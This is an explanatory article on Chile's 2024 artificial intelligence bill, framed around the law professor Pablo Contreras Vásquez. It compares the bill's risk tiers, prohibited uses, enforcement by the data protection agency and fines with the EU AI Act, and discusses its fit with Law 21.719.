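# Pablo Contreras Vásquez on Chile's artificial intelligence bill and its European risk model

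## Who Contreras is and how Chile came to propose an AI law

Pablo Contreras Vásquez is a Chilean law professor who works on data protection, access to public information and the legal treatment of artificial intelligence (AI). On 7 May 2024, President Gabriel Boric's government sent Congress a bill to regulate AI (Boletín 16821-19). The government modelled the bill on the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which imposes stricter duties on uses of AI that pose greater risks to people. Congress has not yet passed the bill. In August 2026, Gutiérrez and Hurtado rated its political prospects as low in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (2026). That month, the government of Boric's successor, José Antonio Kast, was preparing to drop the European model, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026).

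### Contreras's work before the bill

In January 2024 Contreras was an associate professor at the Universidad Central de Chile and director of its Legal Tech chair. His CV appears in Academia Judicial's *Convocatoria Grupo de Reflexión* (2024), a call for a seminar at the academy that trains Chile's judges. He studied law at the Universidad Alberto Hurtado and earned a master's degree and a doctorate in law at Northwestern University in the United States.

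Much of his earlier work concerns personal data. One project, with money from Chile's state research fund Fondecyt, dealt with "informational self-determination", the idea that people should control information about themselves, as a limit on the public's access to government records. From there it is a short step to algorithms, since systems that score or recognise people run on data about them. By 2024 he was leading a second Fondecyt project, on the limits to automated decisions by the state administration. He was also working on algorithmic transparency in the public sector. Several of his publications deal with matters that an AI law has to settle:

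| Year | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho*, edited with Michelle Azuaje | AI and law |
| 2021 | *Orwellian nightmares and drone policing in Chilean Municipalities* | Surveillance by local government |
| 2022 | *Un sistema fragmentado*, with Pablo Trigo and Leonardo Ortiz | Chile's sector-by-sector data protection |
| 2022 | A chapter on workers' data under Law 21.431 | Algorithmic management of platform workers |
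| 2023 | *Reconocimiento facial, ética e inteligencia artificial*, with Karina Soto | Facial recognition |

Two of his talks from 2021 are also relevant. One was on the constitutional dilemmas of regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision. The 2024 bill provides for them. The other was on Sernac, the consumer protection service, as a data protection authority. Chile had no dedicated authority at the time, but it has since created the Personal Data Protection Agency, which would enforce the AI rules under the 2024 bill.

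Contreras and Azuaje led the academy's seminar between April and June 2024, for at most fifteen members of the judiciary. The first session on AI in the courts was scheduled for 7 May, the day the government sent its bill.

The text of Contreras's commentary on that bill was not available, so its title, date, place of publication, length and thesis are unconfirmed. The nearest substitute is *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025), a critical analysis by Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, two lawyers and a mathematician at the Pontificia Universidad Católica (UC), but its criticisms are not evidence of what Contreras thinks. His earlier writings do not establish his position on the bill either. For example, he has published on facial recognition, one of the hardest cases for an AI law, but that does not show which risk tier he would put it in.

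### Regulation by risk and the EU AI Act

The same kind of AI model may suggest a song or help decide who gets a loan, and a single rule for both would be too strict for the song or too lax for the loan. Under risk-based regulation, legislators therefore rank uses by the harm they could do and set duties to match. When Aisén Etcheverry, Boric's minister of science, presented the bill, she drew a similar contrast between an algorithm meant to influence emotions and one that recommends music (Radio Nuevo Mundo, *Gobierno presenta proyecto de ley para regular usos de la inteligencia artificial*, 2024). The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a rare but grave harm can outrank a common nuisance. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to rank uses in advance, and a use that nobody foresaw, or that its maker has ranked too low, escapes the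 duties meant for it.

The EU AI Act has four levels of risk. The top level is a short list of banned practices, including social scoring and certain kinds of harmful manipulation. The second covers high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring, credit scoring or policing, whose providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The third covers systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators, where the main duty is transparency, so that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial material. Everything else, such as spam filters, has almost no new obligations. Chile's 2024 bill also has four levels, from unacceptable risk down to no evident risk.

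The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and EU institutions reached a political agreement on it in December 2023, according to a chronology by DCC UChile, the University of Chile's computer science department. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, two weeks after Boric's bill had reached Congress. Chile's government was therefore working from a text that was politically agreed but not yet law.

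Chilean legislators have reason to care about the EU's AI Act. Campusano and Giesen (2024), in *La ley de inteligencia artificial de la UE*, point to its reach beyond the EU's borders and its potential to become a global standard, which lawyers call the "Brussels effect". A Chilean company that sells an AI system in the EU has to obey the Act wherever its offices are, and it may find it cheaper to make one compliant product than two versions. Governments also write similar rules at home, partly so that their companies face a single set of duties. Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, sees this pattern in several Latin American bills, including Chile's. But a country that copies the Act also takes over definitions and lists that other people negotiated, for a larger market and for regulators with more staff.

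### From a national policy to a deputies' bill

Chile began with a national AI policy, adopted in 2021, which set out the government's aims but placed no duties on companies. Two years later the Ministry of Science began updating one of the policy's three pillars, on governance and ethics. It worked with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and used the agency's method for assessing how ready a country is to apply its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Magliona, Reyes and Lisoni (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, write that the new version also covered the training of specialists, better infrastructure and research funds. A government can promote these things without a statute, but it needs one to impose obligations on companies and back them with fines.

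Congress had meanwhile made a narrower change through Law 21.383 of October 2021, which amended the constitution to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Diez (2024) counts this among the precursors of AI legislation in Chile. Others call such protections "neurorights", and not all Chilean lawyers favour them. The programme of a 2024 conference at the Universidad del Desarrollo (UDD, 2024) lists a talk by a Pablo Contreras on "the myth of neurorights in Chile". The programme omits the speaker's second surname and the name is common, but he is probably the same man.

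The first general bill on AI came from the Chamber of Deputies, where eight deputies filed Boletín 15869-19, on AI, robotics and related technologies, on 24 April 2023. Facultad de Medicina UC's *Minuta Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial y Robótica* (2023) lists signatories from parties ranging from the Communists to the Christian Democrats, along with two independents. In the preamble to their *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024), the deputies argued that AI could bring economic and social development but also new risks to individuals or society as a whole, and that a law should protect fundamental rights against those risks. They cited the EU's regulation as their basis and wrote that the EU had adopted it in 2021, but the Commission had only proposed it that year. Political agreement in Europe came more than seven months after the deputies filed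 their bill.

The 2023 motion would have set up a national AI commission and required companies to get its authorisation before putting the systems it covered into use. This would have let the state stop a dangerous system before it hurt anyone, but it would also have delayed projects. In a later presentation, Etcheverry (2024) cited the market research firm IDC's figure that 56% of AI deployments in Spanish-speaking America take six months or less. Waiting a few months for a licence would have lengthened many of those projects by half, and the commission would have needed enough experts to keep the wait even that short.

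The deputies also needed the government's support for a regulator of this kind, because under Chile's constitution only the President may propose a law that creates a public service or gives one new powers.

The motion went to the Chamber's committee on the future, science, technology, knowledge and innovation. According to Etcheverry, about 100 experts gave evidence on it over eight months. One of them, Gonzalo Acuña, an engineer at the University of Santiago, appeared on 27 September 2023. His presentation, Acuña (2023), *Sesión Comisión Futuro, Ciencias, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación*, analysed the motion's provisions and suggested improvements. The Senate ran a separate working group with five subgroups and more than 100 specialists, and Azuaje, Contreras's co-editor, sat in the subgroup on bias and liability. Etcheverry says the government considered both efforts when it wrote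 its bill and revised its AI policy. She was promoting the bill when she said this, and the number of experts consulted does not show whose advice changed the text.

### Why the government wrote its own bill

The government wrote a new bill rather than try to amend the deputies' motion. According to *Ingresa a la Cámara de Diputados proyecto de ley* (2024), an alert from the law firm Carey, the new text grew out of the work on the earlier bill, the national policy, foreign experience and international recommendations on the ethics of AI.

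The foreign borrowing is visible from the first lines. Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024), the message with which Boric opened the bill, defines AI as machine-based systems that use the information they receive to infer outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual spaces. This is very close to the definition that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Chile, adopted in 2023. The EU's negotiators drew on the same wording, so a company with customers in Santiago and Madrid has a fair chance of getting the same answer in both places on whether its product counts as AI.

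The largest departure from the 2023 motion was to let each company classify its own systems against a list of risks. The government decided against certification or analysis before a system enters the market, Radio Nuevo Mundo reported, so the state would check afterwards and punish if necessary. This suits a country that wants investment and has few inspectors. But it also leaves the first and most consequential judgement to the company, which gains from a low risk ranking, so the scheme can work only as well as the later checks. The government also included measures for smaller companies and the sandboxes Contreras had spoken about three years before.

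The slides *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (June 2025) give four reasons for Chile to legislate: the growing use of AI in critical sectors, risks to fundamental rights, the wish for innovation that people can trust, and the need to keep in step with international standards. They also raise a concern about dependence, because a few companies in a few countries control the cloud services, chips and large general-purpose models on which others build. The deputies had already included a similar concern in their motion, which Facultad de Medicina UC's *Ficha Legislativa* (2024) quotes as aiming for "digital sovereignty". The concern is real, but it is an odd argument for this bill, because rules on risk govern how people use AI systems in Chile and do not give the country chips or data centres.

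Etcheverry's presentation shows that the government had looked beyond Europe, at the American executive order on AI and China's rules for recommendation algorithms. Chile's government wanted a general statute, which the EU had. The American and Chinese measures offered little to copy, because an executive order mainly instructs federal agencies and China was regulating one type of system at a time.

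### The road through Congress

A Chilean bill starts either as a motion by members of Congress or as a message from the President. In the first constitutional stage, a committee of the chamber that received the bill studies it, and the full chamber then votes, first on whether to legislate on the matter and then on the individual articles. The other chamber does the same in the second stage. If it makes changes, the bill returns to the first chamber for a third stage, and any changes that chamber rejects go to a mixed committee of deputies and senators, who look for a common text. Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Informe Semanal de Actividad Legislativa* (2019) records an example from May 2019, when deputies voted 73 to 51, with six abstentions, for the Senate's changes to a constitutional reform that would rename the territory of Easter Island. The majority fell short of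 the special quorum, so the reform went to a mixed committee.

Presidents can attach a degree of urgency to a bill. Boric's bill had the mildest, "simple" urgency, which gives a chamber 30 days to act and which governments routinely renew. Presidents can also propose amendments, including a substitute amendment that replaces the whole text. A new President has the same power over a predecessor's unfinished bills.

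Congress must also consult the Supreme Court when a bill affects the organisation or powers of the courts, and it did so here within weeks. In a report of 21 June 2024, available from the Poder Judicial, Chile's judicial branch, the Court gave the opinion Congress had requested on article 27 and added observations on articles 28 and 29. The bill was then in its first stage, before the Chamber committee that had already been working on the deputies' motion for more than a year. By 1 August the two bills had become one file.

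## The 2024 bill's risk tiers and what it took from the EU AI Act

The bill before the deputies' committee in mid-2024 had 31 permanent articles, according to the full text in Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), whereas the EU AI Act in its original 2024 form has 113 articles and thirteen annexes. The four risk tiers take up most of the bill's first twelve articles. They were still in the version before the Senate in November 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) had reported a month earlier that the government was preparing an amendment without them. Contreras's assessment of the tiers is unconfirmed.

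### Whom the bill covers

Under Article 2, the bill applies to providers who put AI systems on the Chilean market, to deployers domiciled in Chile, and to importers, distributors and providers' representatives there. It also applies to providers and deployers abroad if their system's output is used in Chile. It covers public bodies on the same terms as companies, but does not treat a person who uses AI privately as a deployer.

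Chile's bill covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in Chile, and the EU AI Act has the same rule for output used in the EU. For example, if a bank in Santiago sends customer files to a company in Madrid and uses the scores that the company's model produces, the bill covers both, even if the company has no office in Chile and sells no software there. The EU Act also requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can hold to account. Chile's bill defines such a representative but does not require anyone to appoint one.

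One of the bill's three exemptions is for national defence, and the Ministry of Defence would list the exempt systems in a confidential resolution. The EU's exemption is wider because it also covers national security. Both texts also exempt research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions.

The last exemption in Chile's bill covers open-source components, unless a provider sells them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system. The EU AI Act also regulates open-source systems that fall under its bans or transparency rules, but the Chilean bill omits this. Read literally, the bill treats a component more leniently in a banned system than in a high-risk one, which the government is very unlikely to have intended.

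### Seven prohibited uses

Article 6 bans seven kinds of AI system as incompatible with fundamental rights. Most have a close European counterpart, but the details differ:

| Use that Chile's bill bans | Exceptions in the bill | EU AI Act in its 2024 form |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Imperceptible techniques that lead people to harm their own physical or mental health | Authorised therapy with informed consent | Also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, and other significant harm |
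| (b) Exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty to change behaviour and cause harm; systems that damage honour, integrity or sexual development | None | Has the first part only |
| (c) Sorting people biometrically by sensitive data, if this leads to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment | Authorised therapy with informed consent | Bans deducing listed traits, such as race or religion, from biometric data |
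| (d) Generic social scoring that leads to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment | None | Applies only if the treatment is out of context, unjustified or disproportionate |
| (e) Real-time remote biometric identification in public places | Police, other public security bodies and prosecutors | Bans use by law enforcement, with narrow exceptions |
| (f) Building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | None | Almost identical |
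| (g) Inferring emotions in criminal justice, border control, workplaces and schools | None | Workplaces and education only, with an exception for medical or safety reasons |

The bill and the EU AI Act treat live facial recognition in almost opposite ways. The EU AI Act bans the police from using it in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, stopping an imminent terrorist attack or locating suspects in listed serious crimes. For these uses, the police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority. Chile's bill bans the technology but exempts the police and prosecutors, who may use it to prevent, investigate or punish any *crimen* or *simple delito*, which together cover all but the most minor offences. The bill requires such use to be "in accordance with the law" but does not itself require a judge's permission. A shopping centre could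 not scan its visitors' faces, but the police could do so to look for pickpockets. The ban would therefore restrict private surveillance but do little to limit surveillance by the state. In November 2026 CNN Chile described the exceptions as very limited, which does not fit the 2024 wording.

Other bans are too wide. The second part of article 6(b) covers AI systems that are "harmful and/or affect" people's honour, integrity or free sexual development, especially those of children. It is clearly aimed at tools that make fake sexual images. But a general chatbot that invents an accusation against a real person also affects that person's honour, and the provision does not require intent or serious damage.

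The ban on social scoring has a similar problem. A bank's credit score may classify people partly by their socioeconomic level, and a refused loan is bad for the applicant. In the EU, the bank can argue that it used financial data for a financial decision and treated the applicant in proportion to the risk. Article 6(d) of Chile's bill lacks the limits that make this defense possible. The bank's best argument there would be that a credit score serves one purpose and so is not "generic", but the bill does not define that word.

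Some of this wording probably comes from an earlier European draft. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that banned emotion recognition in the same four settings as Chile's bill, with the same exception for therapy. It also set out general principles for all AI systems, and six of those principles reappear in article 4 of the bill. The EU's negotiators later narrowed the ban on emotion recognition and moved the principles into the Act's preamble, where they are not binding. Chile's bill therefore goes further than the final Act on some points, but it omits the Act's ban on predicting solely from a person's profile or personality whether they will commit a crime.

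### The test and duties for high-risk systems

A high-risk system is lawful if it meets certain conditions. Under article 7, a system is high-risk if it poses a significant risk of harm to health, safety, constitutional rights, the environment or consumers' rights. The system may be a product itself or a safety component of a product, such as the part of an industrial robot that detects a person in its path.

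Much depends on the term "significant risk", which article 3 defines as a risk that results from the combination of its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and its capacity to affect one or more people. Every risk results from such a combination, so the definition lists factors for a company to weigh but sets no threshold for significance. It also mentions only effects on people, although article 7 extends the test to the environment.

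The EU AI Act relies less on an open test. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety check under listed EU laws. It is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if its use appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
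- justice and elections

Chile's drafters kept some of the Act's phrasing without the product rules behind it, which changed the meaning in one place. Under the Act, a safety component can be high-risk whether or not its maker sells it separately from the product. Article 7 of the bill leaves out the reference to a product, so a system can be high-risk whether or not it has reached the market. This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for research and testing.

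Article 8 sets seven duties for high-risk systems. The headings closely follow the EU's, but the European versions are more specific:

| Duty | Chile's article 8 | What the EU AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process over the system's whole life | Tests before sale, against measures chosen in advance |
| Data governance | Suited to the context and purpose, as far as technically possible | Data that represent the people concerned; checks for bias |
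| Technical documentation | Intelligible, and able to show compliance | A detailed list of contents |
| Record-keeping | Capacity to log information and security events | Minimum periods for keeping logs |
| Transparency | Operators and recipients can reasonably understand how the system works | Instructions that state its accuracy and known risks |
| Human oversight | Supervision by technically trained people, in proportion to the risk | Supervisors able to override or stop the system |
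| Accuracy and cybersecurity | An adequate and consistent level | Accuracy figures in the instructions |

Article 8 also allows different standards for smaller companies. In the message, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia defends the bill's brevity, saying that the technology changes quickly and the government preferred broad, simple standards, leaving the details to regulations. That is reasonable for a statute that may take years to amend. But until those regulations exist, a company cannot tell what "adequate" accuracy means for its product.

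The bill is also less clear about who must do what than the EU AI Act, which lists separate duties for providers and deployers. Article 8 of the bill places its duties on "high-risk AI systems", and article 9 requires "the operator" to switch off or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. An operator can be the provider, deployer, importer, distributor or representative. If a hospital buys a faulty diagnostic tool from a distributor, the bill does not specify whether the hospital, the distributor or the tool's provider must act first.

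Article 10 is more definite, but it oddly requires deployers to set up a system to monitor high-risk AI after sale, a job that the EU gives mainly to providers. The hospital would have to collect and analyse performance data on a tool whose inner workings only the maker may know. The article then refers to data "provided by deployers", which makes sense in the European original, where the provider gathers data from its customers. The drafters seem to have changed who bears the duty without adjusting the rest of the passage.

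### Limited risk and no evident risk

The limited-risk tier covers systems with a non-significant risk of manipulation, deception or error in their dealings with people. A customer service chatbot is the typical case. Under articles 11 and 12, providers and deployers must try to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are exempt unless the public uses them to report crimes.

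The bill's duty to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system is weaker than the EU's. The Chilean text uses the verb *procurar*, "to endeavour", while the European text requires providers to ensure the result, so a company in Chile could argue that it tried to inform people and failed. The bill also omits the Act's rules on labelling deepfakes and marking AI-generated material. Articles 11 and 12 would probably not require a label on a fabricated video of a candidate, because someone watching it is not interacting with an AI system in any ordinary sense.

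All other systems fall into the tier of no evident risk, for which the bill sets no specific rules. Article 4 still requires every operator to follow eight principles, including transparency, fairness and consumer protection. One of them would require the operator of a spam filter, for example, to review the filter's long-term effects on society, democracy and the environment. The bill sets no fine for breaching article 4 alone, so the practical burden is small, but these operators still have legal duties.

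### How a system gets its tier

Article 6 specifies which systems are banned. Under article 15, the Council would propose lists of high-risk and limited-risk systems to the Ministry of Science and update them at least every two years. Under article 30, the ministry would issue the lists in a regulation. EU lawmakers put the high-risk list in the Act and allowed the Commission to amend it within set limits. Chile's method is faster when a new use appears. But Congress would have to vote on the bill without knowing which uses will carry the heaviest duties, and a later government could shorten the list without returning to Congress.

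Companies would then classify their own systems against these lists. Silva Ordóñez writes in *Bill regulating artificial intelligence introduced to Congress* that they will have to assess their systems thoroughly. No article states this duty explicitly, but it follows because the bill does not require anyone's approval and a company that misclassifies a system risks a fine. The bill also does not require a company to record how it reached its decision.

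The bill can be read either way on whether the duties of article 8 apply to a dangerous system that is not on the list. Under article 7, such a system is high-risk if it meets the general test. But article 30 says the regulation lists the systems to which those duties apply, which suggests that an unlisted system is exempt. Treating the list as decisive would give companies certainty but leave new dangers unregulated for up to two years. If the general test decides instead, the list is only a guide, and companies must apply a definition with no threshold.

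The timetable adds to the doubt. The law would take effect on the first working day of the year after its publication, but the ministry would have twelve months from publication to issue the regulation. If the law were published in December, it would apply in January, and the list might not exist until the following December. A transitional article appears to delay the rules that depend on the regulation, but it refers to "the regulation of article 25", which deals with fines. The drafters presumably meant article 30.

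The EU also leaves the first classification to the provider, so its approach differs less from Chile's than it may seem. A provider whose system is on the European list, Annex III, can conclude that it poses no significant risk, for example because the system only does a narrow clerical task. The provider must then record its reasons and register the system in a public database. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses the provider does this check itself, and outside bodies mainly check some biometric systems and regulated products such as medical devices. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that shows compliance with EU rules, and registers the system.

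Chile's bill has no conformity assessment, declaration, mark or register. This saves companies money, but the Agency would not know which high-risk systems were in use unless it asked or someone complained. Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, calls the model that Chile took from Europe "preventive". Outside the bans, that label fits the EU AI Act better than the bill, which has preventive duties but no check on compliance before sale.

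The same difference matters for the main objection from the right. The think tank Libertad y Desarrollo (LyD, 2025) noted many similarities with the European rules and warned that the bill could slow the development and use of AI in Chile. The bill's tiers and bans do resemble the Act's, but it requires much less paperwork, so any slowdown would more likely come from uncertainty about which systems are high-risk or banned.

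The Chilean bill's largest omission is rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The EU AI Act requires makers of these models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Chile's bill defines a "technology provider" who supplies models or software to a deployer, and under article 9 that supplier is expected to help switch off a non-compliant system. A Chilean start-up that builds on a foreign model must therefore show that its product is safe, but it has no right to the information it would need from the model's maker.

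Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III, and by August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. Chile would face the same problem, since article 8 of its bill refers companies to recognised standards and the state of the art.

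### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose an American company sells software that reads job applicants' CVs and written answers, scores their skills and personality, and ranks them. A retailer uses it to choose which 20 of 500 applicants to interview.

In the EU the software is high-risk because Annex III lists tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The exception for minor tasks does not apply because the software profiles individuals. The provider must check its data for bias, document the system, assess its conformity, and register it. The retailer must assign trained staff to oversee the ranking and tell applicants that it uses the software. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the software's role in the decision.

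Under Chile's bill, the American company would be a provider and a retailer in Santiago would be a deployer. They would first have to establish whether the software is legal. It classifies people by personality and leads to the rejection of those with low scores, which is close to the wording of the ban on social scoring. The companies could reply that a hiring score is not "generic", and they would probably be right, but they would not need this argument under the EU AI Act.

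The next test is for high risk. Software trained on a retailer's past hiring could learn to score women or older applicants lower, so it poses a plausible risk to the right to equal treatment. The 2024 text does not name hiring, and whether the software counts as high risk would depend on the ministry's list. The version before the Senate in November 2026 sets stricter duties for AI in employment, according to CNN Chile, so a high-risk ranking is likely.

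The provider would then have to meet the seven duties in article 8, but without a formal assessment or registration, and the retailer would have to monitor the software's performance. The bill does not clearly require either to tell applicants about the ranking. The duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine belongs to the limited-risk tier and concerns direct interaction, which may not include uploading a CV. Article 8 requires that a system's "recipients" can understand how it works, but the bill does not define "recipients", which could mean the retailer's recruiters. A rejected applicant's best argument would rest on the transparency principle in article 4, which calls for an explanation of results "where appropriate".

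## Who would enforce the law and how it fits Chilean law

Under the 2024 bill, a rejected applicant would take a complaint to the Personal Data Protection Agency. When the government sent the bill to Congress, the Agency did not exist, and Congress was still debating the law to create it. Congress passed that law, Law 21.719, later in 2024, but the Agency still had no governing council in late November 2026.

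### Ministry, Council, Agency and courts

The Ministry of Science would issue the risk lists and the other detailed rules. In the message accompanying the bill, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia announced a technology and AI department within the Ministry of Science, but none of the bill's articles creates one.

The Council would propose the lists and advise the minister of science, who would chair it or send a delegate. Eight of the other fifteen members would come from ministries and public agencies, three from universities, two from the technology industry and two from civil society. The minister would choose the last seven, who would serve two-year terms without pay. Nine members make a quorum, so if the chair counts towards it, the officials could approve a list with none of those seven present. Article 16 bars people with certain criminal convictions from the Council,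 but the bill has no rule on conflicts of interest, so an industry member could vote on whether their employer's product belongs on the high-risk list.

The Agency would enforce the law through inspections and fines. It could demand information from any operator, summon managers and employees to testify, and rule on complaints. National authorities in the EU can order a company to switch a system off, but the bill does not expressly give the Agency that power. Article 9 leaves that step to the operator.

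The Agency has even less to do when a system causes a serious incident, such as a death or a violation of constitutional rights. Under article 13, anyone may report the incident to the Agency, which informs the operator. The operator then decides whether its system probably caused the harm, and must notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning of the incident. In *Problemas para la puesta en práctica del régimen de responsabilidad civil*, the Chilean lawyers Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern (2025) call the Agency's part superfluous and object that the company under suspicion would investigate itself. They go too far in calling this private enforcement, because the Agency could still open its own case. However, the bill does not require companies to report incidents to the Agency, whereas the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report them to the authorities.

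### From complaint to fine to appeal

Suppose the ministry has put recruitment software on its high-risk list, and the applicant tells the Agency that the retailer's ranking places older people lower. The Agency opens a file, appoints an official to run the case and asks the retailer and the American provider for the software's documentation. If it finds that nobody checked whether the training data suited the purpose, it can bring charges for a breach of the data governance duty in article 8. The bill does not settle whether the Agency should charge the retailer, the provider or both.

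The company has 15 working days to reply. If it disputes important facts, the Agency can allow ten more days for evidence. The Agency must answer every defence in a reasoned decision. The procedure may last no more than six months, which is short for a case that could depend on how a foreign company trained a model. A company also has a reason to stall, since the bill lists no fine for ignoring a request for information. When the Agency sets the fine, it must weigh the length and effects of the breach, the company's size and sales, its efforts to limit the damage and its cooperation.

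The company then has 15 working days to challenge the decision in the Court of Appeals for the place where it is domiciled. The applicant can do the same if the Agency drops the case. The court can suspend the fine if paying it would cause irreparable harm, and it can uphold, change or cancel the penalty. Either side then has 10 working days to appeal to the Supreme Court, which decides without oral argument.

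The Supreme Court found most of this procedure acceptable in its report of June 2024, Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024). The Court would prefer specialised administrative courts. Until Chile has them, it wants uniform rules, because the country has about 100 different procedures for challenging decisions of the administration. It measured article 27 against a model it had adopted in 2021 and suggested several changes:

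- Claimants should be able to choose between the court where the authority made its decision, the court where the decision took effect and the court where any property involved is located.
- Judges should check at the start whether a claim is on time, and let the claimant correct defects.
- The bill should specify what kind of appeal reaches the Supreme Court. The Court prefers cassation, a review limited to errors of law or procedure.

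The first change would solve a problem in the example, because an American provider with no domicile in Chile has no obvious court under article 27. The Court did not comment on the size of the fines or the choice of the Agency as enforcer.

### The size of the fines

The bill has three classes of fine. The table converts them at the rates for 17 November 2026 given in BioBioChile's *Ley de Protección de Datos vuelve a aplazar su entrada en vigencia* (2026), which were 72,440 pesos to the UTM, 1,001.17 pesos to the dollar and 1,102 pesos to the euro.

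| Class | Breach | Maximum in Chile | Pesos | US dollars | Maximum in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Transparency duty for limited-risk systems | 5,000 UTM | 362 million | 362,000 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Serious | Duties for high-risk systems in article 8 | 10,000 UTM | 724 million | 724,000 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Very serious | Putting a banned system into service or using it | 20,000 UTM | 1,449 million | 1.45 million | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

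In the EU, the limit is the higher of the two figures for most companies and the lower one for smaller companies. The fixed maximum of €35 million is about 27 times Chile's. For a company with worldwide sales of €10 billion, the EU limit rises to €700 million, more than 500 times Chile's. A fine of US$1.45 million would have little effect on such a company but could ruin a Chilean start-up, so much would depend on how the Agency used its discretion. Law 21.719 sets the same three ceilings for data protection breaches but, unlike the AI bill, also allows fines of up to 4% of annual sales for larger companies that reoffend.

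The list of punishable breaches is also incomplete. Article 24 covers the duties in article 8 but not those in articles 9, 10 and 13. A hospital that never monitors its diagnostic tool breaks article 10, and a company that refuses to withdraw a faulty system breaks article 9. Neither commits a listed infringement unless it also breaches article 8. The Agency could not easily fill this gap by interpretation, because Chile's constitution requires a statute to describe the conduct that the state punishes.

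Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern see a related constitutional problem in the high-risk tier. They argue that the bill lets a technical body decide the classification when the legislature should set the criteria. A company facing a fine of 10,000 UTM could argue that Congress never defined the violation.

### Why a data protection agency?

The only reason the government's message gives for choosing the Agency is that every AI system depends on data. That reason is good for credit scoring, facial recognition and hiring software, where the harm usually comes from the use of information about people, but weak for an industrial robot that fails to detect a worker in its path. The Agency would need engineers for such a case, and the bill gives it no dedicated AI staff. The science ministry's budget would cover the extra cost in the first year, and the treasury could add to that budget.

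Centro de Innovación UC's *Regulación de IA en Chile* (2024) describes two ways to govern AI, either extending the functions of existing institutions or creating a commission of experts to evaluate and promote new standards. The bill does some of both but connects them poorly, because the Council's experts would advise the minister, while the Agency, which has to judge individual systems, would get only a seat on the Council.

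European countries also differ on who should enforce AI law. Spain created a separate agency to supervise AI. The EU AI Act generally assigns AI used in policing, border control and the courts to data protection authorities or to bodies with equivalent independence. That supports Chile's choice where the state uses AI on people, but has little bearing on AI used in machinery or power grids.

Contreras's view of this design is unconfirmed, but his 2021 talk on Sernac shows that he had already considered putting a body with a different main purpose in charge of data protection.

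### Law 21.719 and its delay

Law 21.719 would help the rejected applicant more than the AI bill would. It gives people a right to object to automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions for consent, contracts and legal authorisation. Even where an exception applies, they can ask for an explanation and for a human to review the decision. The AI bill gives them no comparable right.

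The data law also requires an organisation to write an impact assessment, which analyses risks and safeguards, before it starts processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Systematic automated evaluation of job applicants clearly qualifies. Article 8 of the AI bill lets operators build the bill's risk management into procedures that other laws already require, so the retailer could combine much of the work. It would still have to assess risks that do not come from personal data.

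The two texts are less consistent elsewhere. The AI bill defines profiling as the processing of sensitive data, such as health data, while the data law's definition covers any personal data. The mismatch is harmless for now because no later article of the bill uses the term. A more practical problem is that one hiring system could breach both laws, and the bill does not specify whether the Agency should run one case or two, or how to avoid punishing the same conduct twice.

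Law 21.719 was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, and the Agency was due to be operating by 1 June. Marusic's *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (2026) reported that in August the Agency was still not running and associations of large companies were asking for a postponement. Cooperativa's *Expresidente del CPLT criticó eventual postergación de un año* (2026) reported that Marcelo Drago, a former head of Chile's transparency council, wanted a delay of six months at most, and only to set up the Agency.

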